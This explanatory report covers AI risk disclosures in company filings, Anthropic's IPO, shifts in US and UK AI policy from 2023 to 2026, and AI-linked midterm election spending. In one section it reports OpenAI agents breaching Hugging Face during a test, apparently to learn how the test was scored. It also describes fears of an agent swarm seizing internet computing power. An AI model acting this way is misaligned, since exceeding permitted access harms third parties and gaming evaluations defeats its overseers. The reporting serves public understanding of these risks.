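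Disclosures of AI risks have grown faster. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025 (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). Its earlier release gave 72% for 2025 but covered only filings available by mid-August.

Two academic teams have studied much larger sets of reports. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues analysed more than 30,000 10-K filings, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) covers 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies.

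| Year | S&P 500 calls citing AI (one quarter) | S&P 500 companies listing AI as a risk | All US companies with AI in their risk factors | UK reports mentioning AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | | 4% | 3% |
| 2023 | 180 | 12% | | 10% |
| 2024 | 210 | | 43% | 30% |
| 2025 | 287 | 83% | | 41% |
| 2026 | 337 | | | 66% (339 early reports) |

The figures for all US companies are dated by the year a report covers and the UK figures by the year of publication, so the US figure of 43% should be compared with the UK figure of 41%.

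In 2023, about three times as many S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on an earnings call as listed it as a risk. Now more companies list it as a risk than mention it on a given quarter's call. If those shares are 83% and about 67%, at least half of the index must do both.

Large companies disclose AI risk much more often than small ones. In 2025, 69% of reports from the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, mentioned AI risk, compared with 6% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies. Jaworski and Sutton think the gap probably reflects AIM's lighter rules as well as the companies' size. Smaller US companies may leave risk factors out of their annual reports, which helps explain why the national figure is so far below the S&P 500's. Disclosure also rose clearly in continental Europe after 2023, according to The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape*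 (2026), which covers the S&P Europe 350.

### Which dangers companies name

Reputational risk was the AI risk that S&P 500 companies disclosed most often in the Conference Board's 2025 analysis. Fortune (2025) reports that 38% disclosed a reputational risk from AI and 20% disclosed a cybersecurity risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a different order when they closely read the AI risk factors of 50 companies, with an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition and two on reputation.

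Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers classify the risks. The Conference Board counted both disappointing AI projects and faults in customer-facing AI as reputational risks. If a bank fears that its chatbot will give customers false information, one researcher could classify that as a reputational risk, another as a legal risk and a third as a technical risk.

The UK study used ten categories, and a report could fall into several.

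| Type of AI risk | UK reports, 2023 | UK reports, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and competition | 5.9% | 27.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 4.1% | 25.7% |
| Operations and technical failure | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| Regulation and compliance | 5.1% | 20.5% |
| Reputation and ethics | 3.4% | 15.9% |
| Suppliers | 2.0% | 12.2% |
| False information, including deepfakes | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Workforce | 1.4% | 8.5% |
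| Environment | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.5% | 2.7% |

Competition, the largest category of AI risk that companies list, is poor evidence that they accept the risk story. Many of the companies that list it fear adopting AI too slowly or losing customers to rivals that use AI better. That fear makes sense only if AI is as useful as the abundance story claims.

Companies seldom tell investors about AI's harms to society unless those harms could also hurt the company. In a sample of 50 companies, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of AI putting people out of work, damaging the environment or developing dangerous capabilities. The social risks that companies mentioned most were cyberattacks, fraud and breaches of privacy, which can cost them money directly. The big technology firms also tended to blame outsiders. Meta, for example, told investors that it might lack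 "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI.

The law explains much of this silence, since it requires companies to disclose dangers to themselves and their shares. If a software firm's product let its customers dismiss 10,000 people, its chief executive might present those savings as a selling point on a call with investors. The layoffs would become a risk factor only if they threatened the firm itself, perhaps because angry voters wanted a tax on automation. Annual reports are therefore poor evidence of what executives think about unemployment, one of the public's greatest fears about AI.

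Company reports are also a poor source for tracking AI accidents. Only seven of the 9,821 UK reports that Jaworski and Sutton examined had passages that seemed to describe harm AI had already done. When they read the passages themselves, they found that only five, from four reports, described a real incident.

### How researchers count, and what goes wrong

FactSet uses the simplest method, counting every earnings call in which AI comes up. A call counts the same if a chief executive spends half an hour on AI or an analyst asks one question about it, and if the answer is hopeful or worried. The total shows how widespread the subject has become but not how many companies are telling the abundance story.

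Passages found by keyword searches of annual reports can be about AI without describing a risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked 385 of their matches by hand and found only two unrelated to AI. But when they read 495 sentences from the risk sections, about one in ten did not describe a risk. They also did not measure how many relevant passages their keywords missed. A broader definition of AI produces more matches, and the Conference Board's includes robotics and automation, according to Fortune.

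Jaworski and Sutton used keywords to find passages and a language model to sort them. The model found 97% of the passages about risk, judged against labels that a person had checked, but 18% of the passages it labelled as risk were not about risk. It was much less reliable at sorting passages into the ten categories. Average agreement was 0.33, calculated by dividing the number of labels that both the person and the model assigned by the number that either assigned. For example, a passage would score 0.33 if the person assigned only cybersecurity and the model assigned cybersecurity, regulation and reputation. Some of the model's extra labels were reasonable, but with agreement this low, small differences between categories in the UK table mean little.

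More companies are warning investors about AI, but few of their warnings are specific. Jaworski and Sutton also had the model rate how specific each passage was. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is *boilerplate*, wording that would fit almost any company. A substantive passage would describe, for example, spending £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a given date. In 2025, 41.2% of UK reports mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3% of all reports did so substantively. Most of the others that mentioned risk named a particular area of concern without explaining how the harm could happen or what the company was doing about it. Companies were more concrete about their own use of AI. The model rated 34% of the reports that mentioned AI use as substantive, compared with 10% of those that mentioned risk.

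Companies may stay vague because they have not worked out what could go wrong, or because details could help someone sue them. They also copy each other. Lee, a lawyer at Jones Walker, calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive" and says comparison with similar companies often influences it. If 20 banks adopt a sentence that one law firm wrote, a keyword search will return all 20, even though some may not be worried about AI. Copying also leads to more copying, because once most of its rivals warn about AI, a bank that says nothing will have trouble explaining the omission if something goes wrong.

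Pressure from regulators also leads companies to disclose more about risks. Earlier studies found that companies under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened, and wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance. The SEC's warnings about AI probably explain some of the recent rise in AI risk disclosures, although ChatGPT's release also gave companies good reason to reconsider the risks.

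### Anthropic sells its shares

Anthropic made its promises and its warnings to investors within a month of each other. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the *prospectus* that a company must give investors when it first sells shares to the public. It then held a *roadshow*, a round of presentations to possible buyers. Because Anthropic was still a private company, it had no public earnings calls, but a roadshow serves much the same purpose.

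Amodei said in the roadshow video that "we can create an age of miracles" if the company does things right (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic warned the same investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

Those two quotations overstate the contrast, because Amodei also talked about managing risks in the video, and Anthropic also mentioned cures and higher productivity in the prospectus. But the warnings in the prospectus took up far more space than usual. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%, were about risks. SpaceX, which sold shares in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for risks, or at most about 15%.

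Anthropic had legal reasons to disclose its risks thoroughly. The 1995 protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, and a company can be liable for an important error in its prospectus even if the error was innocent. The finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in prospectuses.

Before Anthropic's IPO filing, *The State of AI* predicted that lawyers would describe dangers to society as risks of regulation, liability and damage to reputation, and they mostly did. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for its safety measures, and listed the consequences as accidents, government intervention and lost reputation, which "could adversely affect our business". It added that an accident at another AI company could hurt it by turning the public against the whole industry.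 A few passages discussed harms beyond the company, including one about AI concentrating wealth and power. Anthropic also raised the possibility of economic disruption "greater in magnitude" than earlier technologies caused, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports.

Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing was. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. The headline of Chakravorti's (2026) opinion piece, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, adds that the company said little about the risks to everyone else.

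Nolan and thezvi can both be right, because the warnings are extraordinary compared with another company's prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, which Nolan quotes, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Companies don't have to give probabilities for the risk factors they list, so one can include both extinction and a shortage of Taiwanese chips without saying which it thinks is more likely.

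Anthropic also described dangers in both fast and slow AI progress. It warned that AI models which help build their successors could advance beyond its ability to check them, which is partly a danger to humanity. But according to thezvi, it also claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself, which is a danger to shareholders.

### Why warnings may not lower the price

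The warnings did not deter investors. Demand was several times the number of shares on offer, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. It announced a price of $83 for about 956 million new shares, or roughly $79 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

People who bought Anthropic's shares may still have taken the risk of extinction seriously. As thezvi remarks, if AI kills everyone, a company's shares and its bonds perform equally badly. Suppose an investor with $100 thinks there is a 10% chance that AI ends humanity, and that otherwise Anthropic's shares will gain 20% and a government bond will gain 5%. On average, her $100 would become 0.9 × 120 = $108 in shares or 0.9 × 105 = $94.50 in the bond. If she thought the chance of extinction was 50%, the figures would fall to $60 and $52.50, but the shares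 would still be the better choice.

An accident that ruined only Anthropic would make its shares worthless but not the bond. If the investor ignored extinction but saw a 30% chance of such an accident, the shares would be worth 0.7 × $120 = $84 on average and the bond $105. Share prices can therefore provide some evidence of investors' fears of lawsuits, regulation or a disastrous product, but very little evidence of their fears of human extinction.

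It is also unclear whether investors reward companies for talking about AI. According to FactSet figures summarised by AllMind, companies that mentioned AI on their calls in autumn 2025 had gained 13.9% on average since the end of 2024, compared with 5.7% for the rest. By March 2026 the pattern had reversed. FactSet found that companies citing AI on their latest calls had gained 1.5% since the end of December, while the others had gained 5.6%.

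Neither comparison measures a reaction to what executives said. Most of the 2025 gains came before the autumn calls. Nearly all technology companies mention AI, so the figures may mainly reflect how technology shares were doing. An *event study* would be a better test. Researchers would compare each share's movement in the hours after a call with the movement expected from the market as a whole, then check whether talk of AI made a difference after accounting for the company's results. Testing the effect of risk factors would be harder, because a sentence copied from a rival gives investors nothing new to react to.

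The investor worries about AI that seem to affect share prices are commercial. The Business Times reports concern about high valuations and technology companies borrowing heavily to build data centers. An investor may accept the abundance story completely and still fear a bubble. If Andreessen is right that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, AI could make the world much richer while its developers' shareholders lose money.

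### Words and commitments

How a company uses its money is better evidence of what it believes than a sentence that lawyers had reason to add anyway. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate. The seven founders each planned to sell about $260 million of shares and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, so each was selling less than 2% of their stake. They evidently expect the company to do well, although a larger sale might have frightened buyers.

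A company that acted on warnings about AI's risks would have to give something up. OpenAI may have done so. Business Today reports that it delayed its share sale and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the delay was to deal with safety concerns. He may well have meant it, but investors were also becoming more cautious about AI companies that autumn, which would have been a good commercial reason to wait.

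Anthropic's computing commitments make restraint more expensive. Customers pay the company according to how much they use its models, but many of its computing costs are fixed, so it would still owe them if its executives decided that the risks in the prospectus justified slowing down. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash and increase the risk of default. These commitments don't show that Anthropic's warnings are insincere, since Amodei has long argued that careful companies should build AI because others will build it anyway.

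## How elite positions changed from 2023 to 2026

The White House went from fearing AI in 2023 to embracing it by 2025, mainly because a new president brought in new people. A common account says powerful people in general made this shift, but it fits other groups poorly. Some leading investors were never cautious, and many prominent researchers kept warning about AI. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress, and the president refused.

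The table describes the most visible people in each American group, who may not be typical of it.

| Group | 2023 | 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Made developers report safety tests | Dropped the requirement and promoted AI | Relied on a voluntary accord |
| Congress | Held hearings but passed no general AI law | Senate refused to block state AI laws | Democrats and some Republicans were drafting binding rules |
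| Laboratory leaders | Warned of extinction and asked for regulation | Disagreed about how much regulation they wanted | Several wanted slower progress |
| Investors | Andreessen opposed restraint | His firm opposed state AI rules | Rushed to buy Anthropic's shares despite its warnings |
| Researchers | Divided, with many signing warnings | Divided, with some calling for a ban on superintelligence | Still divided, with over 1,100 company employees backing a statement on pacing |

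### Warnings and promises in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the eminent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models.

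Altman had already warned about AI in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, when he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk had warned about AI for years too. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI a few months later. Company leaders gave up little by signing the extinction statement, since it didn't commit them to any policy.

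Governments went slightly further. In July 2023 President Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies. In October he signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who hosted the meeting, took a much more alarmed tone than his government's "pro-innovation" policy paper of that March, but he still said Britain would not rush to regulate.

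The caution of 2023 was mostly rhetorical. The strictest new federal rule for advanced models in the United States was a reporting requirement, which gave officials no power to block a model's release. Not everyone shared the caution, either. Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

US federal policy changed little over the next year. In July, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) listed new guidelines on preventing misuse of advanced models among the administration's achievements.

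### California's veto

The next big dispute was over California's SB 1047, a state bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Large majorities in the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

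Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto was consistent with his warning in May that over-regulation could put the state in a perilous position. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

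OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence of a shift. The company argued that the federal government should regulate advanced AI, which was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency but easy to say when Congress was nowhere near creating one. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Leading researchers were split, with Hinton and Bengio in favour and Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun against.

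### Washington changes direction

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He was already skeptical of AI safety warnings as a senator in July 2024, when he worried that big companies' talk of danger would lead to rules that protected them from smaller rivals. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's non-binding declaration.

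The government's AI testing body changed less than officials' speeches about AI did. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), the center still tested the most advanced American and foreign models, and Lutnick also made it the industry's main point of contact in government.

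The AI Action Plan followed in July. In the text that Chiang reproduces, the president's advisers call it a "roadmap to victory" in a race for global dominance. One of them was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI. The advisers recommended faster permits for data centers and less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules. They also recommended research into how models work and tests for national security risks, which cautious researchers had wanted for years. Most of these recommendations would have no effect until agencies acted on them.

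In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a team to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) connects this order with his later actions, where he again argued that regulation must not stifle innovation. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, and Congress had declined to override them. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so many Republicans evidently did not share the White House's position.

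In May 2025, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release powerful models, though he had proposed a similar requirement two years earlier. Hinton and Bengio did not make the same shift, and that October they signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

### Europe, Britain and China

The EU adopted binding rules while the United States was moving away from them. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, rules for high-risk uses will start in December 2027 and August 2028. The EU thus postponed part of its act, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order entirely.

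Britain's shift began under Labour, which won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful AI models. By January 2025 its ministers were promoting a plan for AI "opportunities", and in February they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Their September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on advanced models.

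China is hard to place on a scale from caution to enthusiasm. Its rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Over the same years it promoted its AI industry heavily and signed both the Bletchley and Paris declarations.

### Washington becomes more wary

The Trump administration had begun to take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May 2026, the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an order on AI security, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order lets companies choose to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

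The law firm McDermott called this a "notable evolution" in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The tone changed less. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credits America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The administration was also willing to compel companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns. Biden's order had only required companies to report information. Officials can therefore oppose industry-wide rules and still impose a drastic restriction on one company.

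Companies were also asking for federal rules that month. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework on June 2, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and a Republican and a Democrat released a draft AI bill. On June 4, Anthropic warned that AI was beginning to help build its successors. In *When AI builds itself*, the company said that in a year its models had gone from doing tasks of about an hour and a half to doing 12-hour tasks.

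### The breach and the call for a slower pace

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated in August and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

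Many employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories by July 28, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have signed because of the breach and others because of worries they already had. Since people chose whether to sign, the total doesn't measure what most employees thought.

In his September 12 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because companies were using it to build better AI, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months (by September 2027 at the latest) a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

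He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. The second might require government help, because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems.

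Rival company heads supported the idea of pacing AI development more readily than the details. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote in a reply quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

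Trump rejected Amodei's plan, and so did the Global Times, a prominent state-run newspaper in China. Alberto quotes the newspaper describing the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance.

### From the accord to December

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The signatories also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according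 to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories interpreted it differently from the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg, who had not wanted a general slowdown, praised the accord, which was easy to do because the companies had not agreed to slow anything down.

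In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the administration's June order, contrasting government scrutiny of models with what Trump called "self-policing". The contrast is modest, since both arrangements are voluntary. The accord also resembles the promises Biden obtained in 2023, when companies agreed to outside testing with no penalty for breaking their word.

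The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The former AI Safety Institute got its second new name in two years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which WilmerHale expects Congress to question (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

The accord gained deadlines in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They agreed only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. These promises are easier to check than the ones made in September, but the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

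In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader control of the pace of development. He still thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed that AI could be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Zvi also objects that when a company tries to lead the field in order to improve its safety practices, it encourages rivals to race for better models too.

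Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and members of both parties have since circulated AI bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to manage their risks. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*. But lawmakers have not agreed whether federal rules should replace state ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special panel on AI, which would take work away from their own committees. The president could also veto any bill. Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government,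 welcomes that obstacle in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* and hopes it will produce lighter rules.

### Why Washington changed

The change of government best explains the timing of the 2025 shift. Trump had already promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and he did so within hours of taking office. A policy can change this way without anyone being persuaded. If eight of ten senior officials favour restraint and a new president replaces all ten with a group in which only two do, support falls from 80% to 20% even if none of the 20 people changes their mind.

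Changes of government don't fully explain the shift in elite positions. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, four months before Trump returned to office, and the same party stayed in power in the state. In Britain, the new government moved away from what it had itself promised voters on AI.

Competition with China is the reason American officials give most often for the change, but it was already intense in 2022, when Biden restricted exports of advanced chips. A year later, he still issued an order regulating AI developers. The rivalry seemed more urgent after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, but by then Trump had been promising to repeal Biden's order for over a year.

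The administration's policy towards China is also mixed. It approved sales of advanced chips to China, which is odd if its main aim was to stay ahead, although supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) describes Trump's refusal to cooperate after a summit with President Xi Jinping, even though the White House had just agreed to a hotline with China for AI incidents. Officials may sincerely fear losing the race, but that fear doesn't determine which policy they choose.

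The evidence of lobbying's influence is clearer in the details. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the postponed May draft with the order Trump signed in June. It reports that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to new models, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final order allowed 30. This change is consistent with successful lobbying, but government officials could also have decided for themselves that 90 days was too long. Lobbying is a weaker explanation for why Trump signed the order at all, since the order added scrutiny that companies had not faced before.

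### Why company leaders changed

The breach in July 2026 gave the companies new evidence of danger, and may have persuaded them that rules would not be enough without a slowdown. The timing fits well, since more than a thousand employees had signed a statement by the end of that month, and Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September. The breach can't have created the companies' interest in regulation, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already publishing proposals and warnings in June.

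The June order was more likely a response to new capabilities, especially in hacking, than to any one accident, and Crowell & Moring reads it that way. But evidence alone doesn't determine policy, since Trump and Zuckerberg also knew about the breach and neither concluded that the industry should slow down.

Critics see a commercial motive in Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive suggested that everyone slow down. If all companies worked at half speed, a rival six months behind would need a year to reach Anthropic's current position, so Anthropic could sell the better product for longer. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies study safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

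If that motive were decisive, leading companies would favour a slowdown and those behind would oppose it. Meta fits this pattern, but xAI doesn't, since it trailed the leaders and Musk still agreed with Amodei. Musk had also signed the 2023 call for a pause and supported SB 1047. Commercial stakes can explain almost any statement in hindsight, because a company may profit by reassuring customers or by warning that its product is immensely powerful. A better test is whether a company makes a large sacrifice that its rivals don't, and admitting a team of evaluators is a fairly small one.

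Public pressure can't explain the 2025 shift, because Washington became more enthusiastic about AI while about half of Americans stayed more concerned than excited. Public pressure fits the events of late 2026 better. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 2, a month before the elections, that industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress. Executives who expect new rules have good reason to propose some first. This incentive could explain part of the enthusiasm for legislation that autumn, but not why more than a thousand employees had signed a statement in July.

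All of this evidence comes from what people said and signed in public. Altman may have changed his mind about licensing between 2023 and 2025, or he may have thought in 2023 that a licensing agency was unlikely and that asking for one would look responsible. His testimony is consistent with both explanations. Emails and early drafts would be more revealing, and the new Congress can demand some of them. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to investigate whether industry pressure influenced the government's decisions on chip exports, and they could also investigate whether it influenced the removal of the 60 days from the June order.

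## Donors, campaign spending and the 2026 US midterm elections

Donors on both sides of the dispute over AI spent heavily on the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) quotes a tracker that counted $79 million of spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The super PACs spent most of it in the primaries, and it is hard to find a November result that the money clearly changed. There is much better evidence that voters dislike data centers, though few people seem to have chosen a candidate for that reason.

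### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes how such a group collects a huge sum, spends some of it against candidates who favour rules it opposes, and gives the rest to allies in both parties. Other politicians may then avoid the subject for fear of being targeted next.

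According to federal filings, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026).

Public First supports stronger AI oversight and opposes overriding state laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set it up a few months after Leading the Future was formed. It also has an arm for each party (Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, explaining that opponents of regulation already had "vast resources" (WYSU, 2026). Scripps News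 later reported that the nonprofit had received $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, so the company must have given about $20 million more.

Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge. A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly. If it pays for the nonprofit's lobbyists, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on advertisements.

Several smaller groups joined in. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes Meta's American Technology Excellence Project, which aims to counter state AI rules. Meta also funds super PACs in Texas and California and, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), co-funds another with Google. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours regulation, started in June 2026 to oppose the industry's groups.

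US law bars charities from supporting or opposing candidates, so foundations pay for research and advocacy instead. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on AI's catastrophic risks. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also funds this work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The abundance story has no equally prominent charitable funder that specialises in AI. Its philanthropic support comes partly from libertarian donors who oppose regulation of many industries, such as Charles Koch, a co-founder of the Cato Institute.

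### What the totals count

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars.

| Spending | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Whole election cycle, widest count (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Primaries | $27.4 million | About $23.3 million |
| General election, up to October 26 | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |

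The primary figure for Leading the Future comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The one for Public First is approximate because it is the $50.7 million that Sledge found for both networks in federal records, minus the Leading the Future figure.

On these figures, Public First had spent about $24 million on federal races by late October, less than the $63 million it claims. Super PACs must report what they spend for or against a federal candidate. A network's own total can also include issue advertisements, staff, state campaigns and grants to other groups, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a candidate in California. These other expenses probably explain most of the difference, though only the network's full accounts could confirm it.

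Even the larger totals are modest for a US election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Advertisements that left out AI

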